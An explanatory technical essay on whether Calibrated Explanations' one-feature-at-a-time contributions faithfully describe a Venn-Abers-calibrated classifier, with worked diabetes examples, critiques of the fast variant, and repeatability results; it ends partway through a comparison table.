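# Do one-feature-at-a-time contributions to a calibrated probability faithfully explain the model?

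## Calibrated probabilities, feature contributions and faithfulness

Classifiers in medicine, lending and many other fields give a probability instead of a yes or no, such as a 60% chance that a patient has diabetes. The model is usually too big for anyone to read through and see why it gave 60% rather than 30%. It might consist of several hundred decision trees. Feature contributions are meant to explain a single prediction with one number for each input, or feature, such as age or blood pressure. A feature's contribution is the amount by which it raised or lowered that prediction.

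*Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a set of 768 diabetes records. The method of the same name corrects the classifier's probabilities against past cases, then attaches feature contributions to the corrected probability. For one patient, the corrected probability of diabetes is about 0.6. Glucose contributes 0.11 towards diabetes. The patient's low age and fairly low number of pregnancies each contribute about 0.07 against it, and blood pressure also counts somewhat against it. A doctor would probably take this to mean that high glucose raises the patient's risk and youth lowers it. Whether that reading is justified depends on what the 0.6 and the 0.11 measure.

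### Raw scores and calibration

A classifier's raw score is the number it outputs directly. A higher score points more strongly towards the positive class, here diabetes. Raw scores often lie between 0 and 1 and look like probabilities, but a model can easily give a score of 0.9 to each patient in a group where only 70% have diabetes.

If a model's probabilities are calibrated, about 80% of the cases it gives a 0.8 should be positive (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026, *Classifier Calibration at Scale*). Perfect calibration means E(Y | P) = P, that is, the average label Y (1 for diabetic, 0 for not) among all cases with prediction P equals P.

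Calibration is a property of groups and is rather weak on its own. A model that ignores the patient and gives everyone the overall rate of diabetes is well calibrated but useless. A dummy model of this kind came first when Manokhin and Grønhaug ranked 21 classifiers on one measure of calibration error.

A calibrator is a function that turns raw scores into calibrated probabilities, fitted on labelled cases that the classifier did not see in training. One popular calibrator is isotonic regression, which fits a step-shaped curve that never goes down as the raw score goes up. Suppose six calibration cases, sorted by raw score, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The curve can't be 1 at the third case and 0 at the fourth, so the algorithm merges those two and gives both their mean, 0.5. The fitted values are then 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The height of each step is the share of positive labels among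 the cases on it.

The staircase has a problem at its ends. It gives any new patient with a high enough score a probability of exactly 1, based on two past patients. If that patient turns out healthy, the log loss is infinite. Log loss, the usual penalty for probability forecasts, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. In *Venn-Abers Predictors*, Vovk and Petej (2012) found that plain isotonic calibration had infinite log loss in all their experiments.

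### Venn-Abers

Their remedy was to let the new case into the calibration data before fitting the curve. Nobody knows the new case's label yet, so the method tries both. Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*, give the version that is practical on large data sets:

1. Train the classifier on one part of the data and keep the rest for calibration. Compute a raw score for every calibration case and for the new patient.
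2. Add the new patient to the calibration data with the label 0. Fit the isotonic curve and read off its height at the patient's score. This is p0.
3. Change the patient's label to 1, fit the curve again and read off the height again. This is p1.

The output is the interval [p0, p1]. In the six-case example, suppose a new patient's score falls between the third and fourth cases. With the label 0, the sequence becomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, the middle three labels merge, and p0 is 1/3. With the label 1, the middle three are 1, 1, 0, and p1 is 2/3. The interval from 0.33 to 0.67 is very wide, which is appropriate with only six calibration cases. With more calibration data, a single extra label matters less and the interval shrinks towards one value, as van der Laan and Alaa (2025) describe in *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*.

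People often want a single number all the same. The standard way to get one is

p = p1 / (1 − p0 + p1).

For an interval of [0.55, 0.65] this gives 0.65 / (0.45 + 0.65) = 0.65 / 1.10, or about 0.59.

If the patient turns out healthy, p0 was the right member of the pair to use, and if the patient turns out diabetic, p1 was. Vovk and Petej looked for the p that minimizes the worst-case extra log loss compared with using the right one. The extra loss must then be the same for both outcomes, so (1 − p0)/(1 − p) must equal p1/p, and solving for p gives the formula. The same p comes from treating 1 − p0 = 0.45 as the weight on "healthy" and p1 = 0.65 as the weight on "diabetic", then dividing 0.65 by the total of 1.10.

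The result is slightly closer to 0.5 than the midpoint of the interval is, and it moves further from the midpoint as the interval gets wider. An interval of [0.45, 0.75] has the same midpoint, 0.60, but gives 0.58. So the single value can move a little just because the calibration data are thinner in one region than in another.

Under the Venn-Abers theorem, at least one of the two probabilities is perfectly calibrated if all the cases are independent draws from the same source. This is the probability computed with the patient's true label, because adding that label to the data makes the patient one more member of the pool, and each step of the curve is the average label of the cases in it. The theorem does not imply that this patient's own true risk lies between 0.55 and 0.65. It also doesn't apply to the merged value p, as Vovk and colleagues point out, although the merged values did well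 in their tests. Vovk and Petej merged the pair only to compare methods, and recommended keeping both numbers because the width of the interval is useful information about uncertainty.

Manokhin and Grønhaug tested five calibrators on their 21 classifiers. Venn-Abers did best on average, cutting log loss by 14%, and it helped in 63% of instances. But some of the strongest models, including the boosted-tree system CatBoost, seldom improved and could get worse. Part of the damage may come from having fewer cases for training when some are set aside for calibration, rather than from the calibrator itself.

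### Contributions, sums and interactions

In Calibrated Explanations, a feature's contribution is the difference between the patient's calibrated probability and the group average, which is the average calibrated probability over other values of that one feature. The papers call this contribution a feature weight. Glucose's contribution of 0.11 means that if this patient had other glucose readings, with everything else the same, the probability would average about 0.49.

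*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys many other methods, whose contributions follow a stricter rule for adding up. An additive explanation describes a prediction as a baseline plus one contribution per feature. The baseline is the model's output for a reference input, or the average output over many. If the contributions sum exactly to the prediction minus the baseline, the explanation has completeness. The diabetes contributions don't follow this rule. Each feature has its own group average, so there is no common baseline, and 0.11, −0.07, −0.07 and the rest need not add up to any particular value.

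Whether a breakdown like this can be faithful depends on interactions, which are joint effects of two or more features that differ from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of dozing off during an evening film. A glass of wine alone raises it to 20%, and so does an allergy tablet that causes drowsiness. If the effects added up, both together would raise it to 30%. Suppose they raise it to 60% instead. The extra 30 percentage points come only from the combination.

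Suppose we explain the 60% one feature at a time. Removing only the wine lowers the chance by 40 points, and removing only the tablet also lowers it by 40 points. Both statements are true, but these contributions add up to 80 points, while the wine and the tablet together added only 50.

Completeness fixes the total of the contributions but not how it is divided among the features. Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies two inputs, x1 × x2, in a case where both equal 1. If both inputs are 0 in the baseline, the Shapley value (a feature's effect averaged over every order in which the features could be added) gives each input half the credit. If the baseline instead has x1 at 1 and x2 at 0, x2 gets all the credit. Both sets of contributions sum correctly for the same model and prediction.

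### What "faithful" means

People use "faithful", and similar words like "reliable", for several desirable properties of explanations. For contributions, the relevant property is accuracy about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, ask that it reflect the model's behaviour for a particular input. Behaviour is easier to check, because anyone with access to the model can change an input and watch the output. Under either definition, an explanation can be faithful even when the prediction is wrong, and it can then help a developer find the fault.

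US law requires a lender that turns down an application to give its principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues argue that both the regulations and their purpose require those reasons to reflect the real basis of the model's decision.

Faithfulness in this sense comes in degrees. A few numbers leave out most of a model made of several hundred trees, so a critic can always find some input where the explanation is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg think that searching for such counterexamples is unproductive, and that it is more useful to establish how faithful a method is, for which models and which inputs. That is hard to measure. Shanklin and colleagues show that three established tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

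An explanation can be faithful to the model without being accurate about the world. Löfström and colleagues argue that a high-fidelity explanation of a badly calibrated model will probably do more harm than good, because the model misrepresents reality. That is a good reason to calibrate, but calibration only brings the probability into line with observed frequencies. It doesn't show that a feature causes the outcome. Glucose's contribution of 0.11 describes how the model's output changes when someone enters a different glucose value. It isn't evidence that a glucose-lowering drug would lower this patient's risk by 11 percentage points. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) lists mistaking a cause inside the model for a cause outside it among the field's standard confusions. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues found a related tension in Shapley-value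 methods, where the analyst has to choose between following the model and following the patterns in the data. They compared the options on credit risk and biological discovery, and a different one did better in each.

An explanation can also be persuasive, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausible, without being accurate. They use a thought experiment to show why user studies can't detect the difference. A text classifier's "explanation" highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights contain no information about how the classifier reached its answer. In their view, the worst case is something like a judge reading a convincing but false account of why a model rated a defendant as likely to reoffend.

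### Two questions about the diabetes patient

The doctor with the 0.6 and the list of contributions therefore has two things to worry about. One is how the list handles interactions. If glucose matters much more in older patients than in younger ones, a list with one number per feature has no separate entry for this joint effect. The effect might be counted twice, as it was with the wine and the tablet, split between the features by some rule, or left out.

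The contributions describe the classifier and calibrator together. The classifier produced a raw score, the calibrator turned it into 0.6, and the contributions explain the 0.6. Because the calibrator is a step function, a change in glucose might move the raw score noticeably without changing the calibrated probability, if both scores fall on the same step. The calibrator can also create interactions between features that the classifier never had, because a sum of separate feature effects is no longer additive after it passes through a step function.

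## How a contribution relative to a group average is computed

To find the group average for glucose, the method makes copies of the diabetes patient's record, each with a different glucose reading and every other feature unchanged. Because only glucose changes, its 0.11 is a leave-one-out contribution.

The result depends heavily on which replacement values the method tries.

### Choosing the replacement values

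For a categorical feature, such as blood type or a yes/no answer, the method tries every value except the actual one. In one example from Löfström and colleagues, a model predicts whether a member of the US Congress is a Republican from votes cast in 1984. Each vote is either for or against, so there is only one other value to try. The vote on freezing physicians' fees has the largest contribution. That contribution is the probability of "Republican" with the real vote minus the probability with that vote reversed. If a feature had four possible values, the method would average the probabilities for the other three. The average is unweighted, so a rare value counts as much as a common one.

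A numerical feature such as glucose has too many possible values for that. The method goes through these steps instead:

1. Find cut-off values for the feature. The software borrows a routine from LIME, another explanation method, which looks for cut-offs that separate the two classes well.
2. Pick the cut-off closest to the patient's own value, and split the values in the calibration data into two groups, one on each side of it.
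3. In each group, take the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, which are the values a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up the sorted list.
4. Make a copy of the patient with each of these values and compute its calibrated probability.
5. Average the three probabilities from the far side of the cut-off, where the patient's own value does not lie. This is the group average.

The formula for both types of feature is

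contribution of f = p − (Σ p′) / (|V_f| − 1).

Here p is the patient's calibrated probability, each p′ is the calibrated probability for one alternative, and |V_f| is the number of options for feature f, including the patient's own. Blood type, with four options, has three alternatives, so the sum has three terms and the divisor is 3. Glucose has only two options, above and below the cut-off, so the divisor is 1 and the only p′ is the average from step 5.

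Löfström and colleagues use a single cut-off, even when a value lies between two, because the probabilities at the two ends may be very different and their average hard to interpret. For a patient with a blood pressure of 75 and cut-offs at 60 and 90, mixing replacement values from below 60 and above 90 could mean averaging probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The disadvantage of a single cut-off is that the contribution covers only one direction. If 90 is the nearer cut-off, the contribution reflects what happens at high blood pressure and ignores low blood pressure.

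Someone also has to choose which features to treat as categorical. In their experiments, Löfström and colleagues did this for every feature with fewer than ten distinct values. A count from 0 to 8 is therefore replaced with each of its other values, in both directions, while a count from 0 to 15 is replaced with three values from one side.

The developers distribute the method as a free Python package, calibrated-explanations. Its main file, *Source code for calibrated_explanations.core.calibrated_explainer*, sets the three percentiles as a default that users can change. Since version 0.10.3, the package has by default based the rule conditions on the model's predictions instead of the observed outcomes. Upgrading could therefore change a cut-off, and with it a contribution, even if the model is the same. The procedure doesn't sample patients at random, so the same patient, classifier, calibration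 data and settings always give the same contributions.

### The diabetes patient

The glucose cut-off for this patient is 106.5, and the patient's reading is above it, so the replacement values come from calibration patients with readings of 106.5 or less. The percentiles and probabilities below are invented, but they give the published contribution.

| Glucose in the copy | p0 | p1 | Calibrated probability |
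|---|---|---|---|
| 84 (25th percentile) | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 94 (50th percentile) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 101 (75th percentile) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The contribution is 0.60 − 0.49 = 0.11.

The contribution of 0.11 is calculated from only one glucose reading above the cut-off of 106.5, the patient's own. Löfström and colleagues describe it as a contribution towards diabetes that holds as long as glucose stays above 106.5, but the formula can give a different contribution for another reading in that range. If the same patient had a reading of 110, the calibrated probability might be 0.52. The group average would still be 0.49, so the contribution would fall to 0.03.

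The package can also produce alternative explanations, which the original paper calls counterfactual. These list the new probability and its interval for each changed feature, instead of a difference. They can use several cut-offs per feature, and a numerical feature can have up to two rules, one for lower values and one for higher values. For the diabetes patient, one of these rules is glucose below 152.5, and Löfström and colleagues note that this small reduction may be enough to change the prediction to non-diabetic. The rule has to exclude the patient's actual value, so the patient's reading must be at least 152.5, and all the copies behind the 0.11 must have readings at least 46 units lower than that reading. The contribution therefore compares this patient with someone whose glucose is much lower, and does not show the effect of a modest drop to, say, 140.

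### The uncertainty bounds

Venn-Abers gives every copy an interval from p0 to p1 as well as a single probability, and the method uses these to put bounds on the contribution:

- p − average of the p0 values = 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15
- p − average of the p1 values = 0.60 − 0.53 = 0.07

So glucose contributes 0.11, with bounds of 0.07 and 0.15. The higher probability gives the lower bound because the formula subtracts it. In the published example, the bounds for blood pressure lie on both sides of zero, which Löfström and colleagues take to mean that the feature may have no effect on the prediction.

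Both formulas use the single value p for the patient, even though the patient's probability also has an interval. Suppose that interval is [0.56, 0.66], which gives a p of 0.60. The difference would be 0.03 if the patient's true probability were 0.56 and the copies averaged 0.53, but 0.21 if those values were 0.66 and 0.45. The range of 0.07 to 0.15 omits this uncertainty, so it can look reassuringly narrow when the patient's own probability is poorly known.

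The range from 0.03 to 0.21 is probably too wide, though, because the patient's probability and the copies' probabilities are calibrated on the same data. If the calibration set happens to contain too many diabetics with scores in this region, both numbers will be too high, and part of the error will cancel in the subtraction. How much cancels depends on how the errors are correlated, which the method doesn't estimate. It is safer to read the bounds as a rough indication of how sparse the calibration data are around the copies than as a confidence interval for the contribution.

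### Why the contributions don't share a baseline

Each contribution gives back the patient's probability when you add it to its own group average:

| Feature | Group average | Contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 0.49 | +0.11 | 0.60 |
| Age | 0.67 | −0.07 | 0.60 |
| Pregnancies | 0.67 | −0.07 | 0.60 |

Each row is correct as a separate comparison, but adding up the contribution column is misleading. The three contributions sum to −0.03. If the explanation had completeness, this sum would equal 0.60 minus a baseline, so the baseline would have to be 0.63. But 0.63 is neither the model's output for a reference patient nor an average over patients. Including blood pressure would change the figure slightly, but not the argument.

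With n features and a group average m_f for each feature f, the number that makes the sum work is

p − Σ (p − m_f) = Σ m_f − (n − 1) p.

The baseline, p minus the sum of the contributions, depends on p and on every group average, so each patient has a different one. It can also fall outside the range 0 to 1. Suppose a classifier gives 0.9 when ten conditions all hold and 0.5 when one or more fail. For a case that meets all ten, changing any single feature lowers the probability by 0.4. The ten contributions sum to 4.0, so the baseline would be 0.9 − 4.0 = −3.1.

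That classifier has an extreme interaction, because each condition matters only if the other nine hold. Suppose instead that the calibrated probability were a sum of separate effects, one per feature, so that changing glucose had the same effect whatever the patient's age. The contributions would then add up to the difference between the patient's probability and that of an imaginary patient whose features each have the average effect of their replacement values. This would be a sensible baseline for one patient, but not all patients would share it. Someone with a glucose reading of 90 is below the cut-off of 106.5, so their replacement values come from above it. A patient on the other side of the cut-off has a different reference group, and therefore a different baseline, even if the model has no interactions.

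So the contributions aren't strictly an additive decomposition, and the developers don't present them as one. In *Fast Calibrated Explanations*, a paper on a quicker version of the method, Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues (2024) warn that the feature weights are "not cumulative" and that readers must consider each feature by itself.

A user could easily miss this, because the standard chart, like many charts of additive explanations, draws all the bars from a single zero line. It doesn't show the group averages, which are in the metadata for each explanation. In *Interpret calibrated explanations*, the user guide for the calibrated-explanations package, the developers recommend comparing the prediction for the changed feature with the original prediction to see the feature's marginal impact. This is good advice, because users are much less likely to misread 0.60 against 0.49 than a bar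 of length 0.11.

### Regression and more than two classes

*Calibrated Explanations for Regression* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2023) applies the same procedure to models that predict a number, such as a house price. It replaces Venn-Abers with a calibrator that adds each of the model's errors on the calibration cases to the new prediction, which gives a spread of likely prices. The median of this spread is the calibrated prediction, and a contribution is a difference between medians, in dollars instead of percentage points. The paper also describes joint rules that change several features at once.

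In the simplest version, every house gets the same set of errors, so the correction is the same for the real house and its altered copies and cancels in the subtraction. If the model's prices are all $20,000 too low, calibration raises the prediction by $20,000 and doesn't change the contributions. The correction no longer cancels exactly if the user scales the errors by how difficult each house is to price. In classification, there is no reason to expect any cancellation, because the calibrator is a step function and can move two raw scores by very different amounts.

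The regression version can also explain the probability that a price is below a chosen threshold. This is a yes/no question, so the contributions are again differences in probability.

For problems with more than two classes, the method takes the class that is most probable after calibration and treats all the others as "not this class". Each contribution then refers only to the probability of the predicted class. If a feature lowers that probability by 0.10, the contribution doesn't show which other classes became more probable. The current package has an experimental option that produces a separate explanation for each class.

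### Fast Calibrated Explanations

The standard method needs six altered copies of the patient's data for each numerical feature, and the classifier has to score every copy, which takes time when there are many features. Löfström and colleagues used a random forest of 100 decision trees and measured 0.034 seconds per case on the diabetes data, but 1.336 seconds on a software-engineering data set with 38 features.

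The fast version does the altering in advance, and it alters the calibration data instead of the patient. For glucose it works like this:

1. Make several copies of the whole calibration set. The default is five.
2. Add random noise to the glucose values in these copies. (For a categorical feature, shuffle the values among the cases.) Leave the other features and the true labels alone.
3. Run the classifier on the altered cases and fit a Venn-Abers calibrator to the scores it gives them.

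After doing this for every feature, the software has one special calibrator per feature, plus an ordinary one fitted to the unaltered data. For a new patient, the ordinary calibrator gives the probability p and the glucose calibrator gives a second probability. The contribution of glucose is p minus the second probability.

The fast version reduced the average time per case over 25 data sets from 0.220 to 0.002 seconds, though a few slow data sets account for much of that gap. The median time for the standard method was 0.045 seconds, and by that measure the fast version is about 30 times faster. Its setup takes about 25 times longer, but it happens once and takes only about a thousandth of a second.

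The faster method changes what a contribution means. Suppose 60% of the calibration patients with raw scores around 0.62 have diabetes. After the software adds noise to the glucose values, some patients score around 0.62 only because of the noise, and perhaps 50% of all patients with such scores have diabetes. Glucose then contributes 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. This contribution measures how much weaker a score of 0.62 would be as evidence of diabetes if the glucose readings behind such scores were unreliable. It doesn't measure the effect of giving this patient a different reading, because the patient's own data never change.

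Löfström and colleagues blur this distinction in an example where they explain a prediction that a house will sell for more than $490,000. The algorithm gives new grades only to the calibration houses, and that house keeps its real grade. Yet they read the grade's contribution as the drop in probability if the house's grade had been assigned at random, as in the calibration set.

### Equal scores give equal contributions

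A Venn-Abers calibrator uses only one fact about a new patient, the raw score. It has no access to the patient's glucose or age except through that score. In the published algorithm for the fast version, the ordinary calibrator and the glucose calibrator both receive the unaltered patient, and therefore the same raw score s. If C is the ordinary calibrator and C_f is the one for feature f,

contribution of f = C(s) − C_f(s).

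The right-hand side depends on the patient only through the raw score s, so two patients with the same raw score must get the same contribution for every feature.

A classifier might give the same score, 0.62, to a 25-year-old with very high glucose and a 60-year-old with low glucose. The standard method would probably give glucose a positive contribution for the younger patient and a negative one for the older patient, with the opposite pattern for age. The fast method gives both patients the same contributions. If glucose gets +0.10 for the younger patient, it also gets +0.10 for the older one, even though the older patient's low glucose lowered the score.

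This would happen all the time with some classifiers. If a forest has 100 trees that each vote yes or no, and the score is the share of yes votes, there are only 101 possible scores, so the fast method could produce at most 101 different lists of contributions for an entire population.

In the 2024 paper, Löfström and colleagues recognise a related problem in ordinary regression, where the features' contributions keep the same relative sizes in every case and only the overall scale varies. They call the fast version clearly less useful there, and write that explanations of probabilities don't have the same issue. The relative sizes can indeed vary for probabilities because the calibrators are different curves, so glucose can matter more than age at a score of 0.62 and less at 0.90. But the pattern of contributions still depends only on the score.

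An exception arises when the user calibrates separately for different categories of patients, such as men and women. Two patients with the same score can then get different contributions if they are in different categories, because their calibrators differ. The argument still holds within each category.

The public code is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it. In the main file, fast mode keeps a list of calibrators, while standard mode has only one. The calculation is in a separate plugin, so the main file doesn't show whether the plugin passes the unaltered case to each calibrator, as the algorithm does. Anyone with the package could check this by running fast mode on two cases with equal raw scores but different features.

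The documentation doesn't help much either. The page calibrated-explanations' *Use external plugins* describes the fast mode as using "sampled perturbations" and puts the speedup at 2 to 10 times, far below the 30 or 100 times in the paper. It labels the mode experimental and advises against using it in production without thorough testing. The reference page, calibrated-explanations' *calibrated_explanations.explanations.FastExplanation*, describes these explanations as "SHAP-like", after the SHAP method, which estimates Shapley values. That label is misleading if it makes readers expect completeness, because each feature has its own comparison value, C_f(s), and the differences need not add up to p minus a shared baseline.

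The amount of noise also matters. By default, the method adds uniform noise to a numerical feature, up to a set fraction of the feature's range in either direction. The paper uses a fraction of 0.5, but the current code defaults to 1. If glucose readings in the calibration data run from 60 to 200, the range is 140, so with the current default a reading of 100 can become anything from −40 to 240. A classifier trained on real patients has never seen a negative glucose reading, so its score for one means very little. Löfström and colleagues list values outside the natural range of the data as a problem for future work.

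## The view that exact definition and calibration make contributions faithful

Helena Löfström, Tuwe Löfström and their colleagues developed Calibrated Explanations because they thought existing explanations were unreliable for several reasons. They hold that an explanation is reliable only if it matches the model closely, the model is well calibrated, and users can see how uncertain each number is. They argue that their method meets all three conditions.

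### A difference between model outputs

They most want to improve on LIME, which makes thousands of randomly altered versions of a case, gets the model's prediction for each, and fits a linear formula to the results. A feature's contribution is its coefficient in that formula. The formula is a surrogate, a simpler stand-in for the model, and its coefficients can mislead because the random sample differs from run to run and because the formula may fit the model badly.

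Suppose a model gives a diabetes probability of 0.2 for glucose readings below 120 and 0.7 for readings above it, and the surrogate is a straight line. If the altered readings are spread evenly within 10 units of 120, the best line rises by 0.0375 per unit of glucose. If they are spread within 50 units, it rises by only 0.0075 per unit. The model has a single jump of 0.5 and no slope anywhere, so neither coefficient describes something it computes. (LIME usually sorts readings into ranges first, which makes this less severe, but it still fits a formula.)

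Calibrated Explanations uses no surrogate model. Anyone with the classifier and the calibration data can recompute the diabetes patient's glucose contribution of 0.11 from four predictions, one for the patient and three for the altered copies. This is why Löfström and colleagues claim high fidelity for these contributions.

An exact definition is an advantage over LIME, but less of one over Shapley values, which are also defined exactly in terms of differences between model outputs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes how the common program KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a formula to predictions made with some features replaced by values from other cases. More computing time reduces the estimation error. Löfström and colleagues object to Shapley values for other reasons, mainly that they take a long time to compute and that their baseline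 can be hard to interpret.

An exact definition also doesn't guarantee a sensible comparison. Someone could define glucose's contribution as the change in the prediction when the reading becomes 1,000. That number would be just as exact, but a doctor would learn very little from it. The 0.11 is correct, but it measures only the difference between this patient's probability and its average at three lower glucose readings.

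### Calibrating before explaining

The argument for calibrating first is that an explanation can describe a misleading model perfectly. Suppose an overconfident classifier gives a patient a raw score of 0.95, and the score averages 0.55 at lower glucose readings. Glucose then contributes 0.40 to the raw score. If only 75% of patients who score around 0.95 have diabetes, and 52% of those who score around 0.55, glucose contributes 0.23 to the calibrated probability. A doctor who relied on the 0.40 would overestimate how much glucose matters to the risk estimate. Löfström and colleagues expect people misled like this to eventually stop using the explanations.

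According to the developers' citation page for calibrated-explanations, the idea came from a 2023 study of LIME by Helena Löfström, Tuwe Löfström, Ulf Johansson and Cecilia Sönströd. They used random forests and XGBoost (a boosted-tree system) on 25 public data sets with yes/no outcomes. They calibrated the models with Venn-Abers or Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the raw scores, and looked at how calibration affected the LIME explanations.

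The constant and coefficients of a LIME explanation add up to a probability, so the study could score explanations in the same way as forecasts, using log loss and expected calibration error. The latter sorts predictions into groups and averages the gap between the predicted and observed rates. For example, a group with an average prediction of 0.8 in which 70% of cases are positive has a gap of 0.1. Explanations of the better-calibrated models were also better calibrated, and their scores on both measures moved closer to the models' own.

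This is decent evidence that calibration improves the total, but it is little evidence about the separate contributions. If LIME gives glucose 0.20 and age 0.05, swapping the two numbers doesn't change the total, so the log loss and calibration error stay the same too. The test also doesn't apply to Calibrated Explanations, because that method's contributions don't add up to a probability.

### Are the altered copies calibrated?

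*Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025) cites the Löfström group's work as some of the first empirical evidence that basic calibration might help explanations. The full version of that paper, *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), supports the general idea but reports a problem with calibrating only on ordinary cases.

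They consider methods that alter some features and watch the prediction change. For a set of features S, they measure how much the model's average log loss improves when it receives the real values of S, compared with when every feature is altered. They prove that

improvement = baseline bias + information about the outcome − calibration error.

The baseline bias is the distance between the true class rates and the model's predictions when all features are altered. The information term is how much information the model's output carries about the outcome when only the features in S are intact. The last term is the calibration error of that output. A feature can therefore carry useful information but look unimportant because the model is badly calibrated on the altered inputs.

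Decker and colleagues also give a bound for individual explanations, but it is too loose to be useful. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared difference between the actual contributions and those from a perfectly calibrated model is at most twice the largest calibration error plus √(8 log(1/δ)). For 95% confidence, the square-root term alone is about 4.9, but the squared difference can never exceed 4 because contributions to a probability lie between −1 and 1.

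Their experiments are more informative. They trained two types of neural network on four tabular data sets and replaced features with their average values. The ordinary calibrator was temperature scaling, which divides the network's outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. When fitted to unaltered cases, it increased the largest calibration error on altered cases in seven of the eight combinations of network and data set. The error rose from 0.48 to 0.60 for one network on credit data. Fitting a separate constant for each level of alteration instead reduced that error to 0.05 and also reduced the error in the other seven combinations.

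Standard Calibrated Explanations also fits its calibrator to unaltered patients and applies it to altered copies. The Venn-Abers theorem doesn't cover those copies, because they don't come from the same source as the real patients. A copy might combine a low glucose reading with a weight and age that rarely go with it. So Löfström and colleagues go beyond the theorem when they write that the feature weights are calibrated too. In their own robustness test, they avoided artificially altered test cases because these might not resemble real ones.

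The problem is probably milder here than in the neural-network experiments, because Calibrated Explanations changes one feature at a time, and Decker and colleagues found that calibration error on tabular data tends to grow as more features change. Their results concern a different calibrator and different models, so they don't measure the error for Venn-Abers with a forest.

The fast version fits its calibrators to altered cases, which is close to the remedy Decker and colleagues recommend, but its published algorithm applies them to the patient's unaltered data. Applying them to copies of that data with the same kind of noise would be closer to the remedy.

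### Uncertainty as part of the explanation

Löfström and colleagues point out that a model can give a high probability without having seen many similar cases. They intend the bounds on each contribution to reveal when this happens. In a liver-disease example, the contributions of two blood measurements have the same upper bound, but the lower bound is much lower for one than for the other. A user who saw only the bars would miss that difference and might rely on the less certain contribution.

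*Ensured* (Löfström, Löfström and Hallberg Szabadvary, 2024) extends this to explanations that list which changes to a case would make its prediction less uncertain. The motivating example is a predicted probability of 85% that is itself highly uncertain.

With Venn-Abers, there is a limit to how uncertain an 85% prediction can look. Rearranging the formula for the single value p gives

p1 − p0 = p1/p − 1.

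Since p1 can't exceed 1, the interval is at most 1/p − 1 wide. That is about 0.18 for a p of 0.85 (an interval from 0.82 to 1) and 0.67 for a p of 0.60. A wider interval would pull p towards 0.5, so the probability already reflects some of the uncertainty. The intervals are therefore most useful for mid-range predictions like the diabetes patient's.

The interval also defines "similar" patients by raw score alone, which is narrower than what a doctor would expect. A patient with a very unusual combination of age, glucose and blood pressure can still have a common raw score and therefore get a narrow interval. Narrow bounds on a contribution thus don't show that the data included many patients like this one.

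A wide interval can be ambiguous too. *ConformaDecompose* (2026), co-written by both Löfströms, examines intervals for numerical predictions and gradually reduces the weight of less relevant calibration cases. In an example described by the research centre RC Trust (2026), data from much older cars had widened the price interval for a fairly new, low-mileage used car. Giving those data less weight reduced the interval's width from about $4,855 to $4,545. The narrower interval no longer has the original coverage guarantee, so *ConformaDecompose* offers it only as a diagnosis.

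### Repeatability on 25 data sets

In the original paper on Calibrated Explanations, Löfström and colleagues tested the method in two experiments, again on 25 data sets with yes/no outcomes. They chose 20 test cases from each data set and explained each case 30 times, for both random forests and XGBoost. For each case, they took the feature that most often had the largest contribution and measured how much that contribution varied over the 30 runs.

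The stability experiment changed only the random seed and kept the model and calibration data fixed. The average variance was below 10⁻³², which is rounding error. This is a clear improvement on LIME, where a new seed can change the explanation. But the result was guaranteed because the method uses no random sampling, and Löfström and colleagues themselves call the method stable by definition.

Löfström and colleagues tested robustness by redrawing the training and calibration data and training a new model for each run. The average variance of the top contribution was 0.015 for XGBoost and 0.012 for random forests, while the models' uncalibrated probabilities had a variance of 0.016 in both cases. They conclude that the method is fairly robust, because the contributions vary about as much as the predictions they explain.

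A variance of 0.015 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.12, so a typical top contribution moved by about 12 percentage points between runs. On the diabetes data, the standard deviation was about 0.13 for XGBoost and 0.12 for random forests, while glucose's contribution for the example patient is 0.11. If the researchers had drawn a different sample of patients, that contribution could easily have been close to zero or twice as large.

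The results also differed greatly between data sets, which the averages don't show. With XGBoost, the top contribution varied more than the model's probability on 10 of the 25 data sets. With random forests, the top contribution had a variance of 0.030 on the liver data, against 0.017 for the model's probability. On the German credit data its variance was only 0.005, but that might just be because the contributions there are small.

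Both experiments measure repeatability, not accuracy. A program that gave glucose a contribution of 0.1 for every patient and every model would have zero variance in both, but it would be useless. A method that assigns 40 points each to the wine and the tablet will likewise do so on every run, even if that describes their joint effect badly. The experiments also don't compare the contributions with the classifier's behaviour before calibration. The calibrated-explanations project's *Theory & literature* page describes the method as "stress-tested" on the 25 data sets, which is reasonable for repeatability but not for accuracy.

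### Later evaluations

In the paper on the fast version, Löfström and colleagues compared the methods on 31 regression data sets, with outcomes rescaled from 0 to 1. They applied LIME and SHAP to calibrated models too, so the comparison is fairly even. The table gives the median variance of the top contribution when the data and model change, and its square root.

| Method | Median variance | Square root |
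|---|---|---|
| Fast Calibrated Explanations | 0.000032 | 0.006 |
| SHAP | 0.00011 | 0.010 |
| LIME | 0.00056 | 0.024 |
| Calibrated Explanations | 0.0029 | 0.054 |

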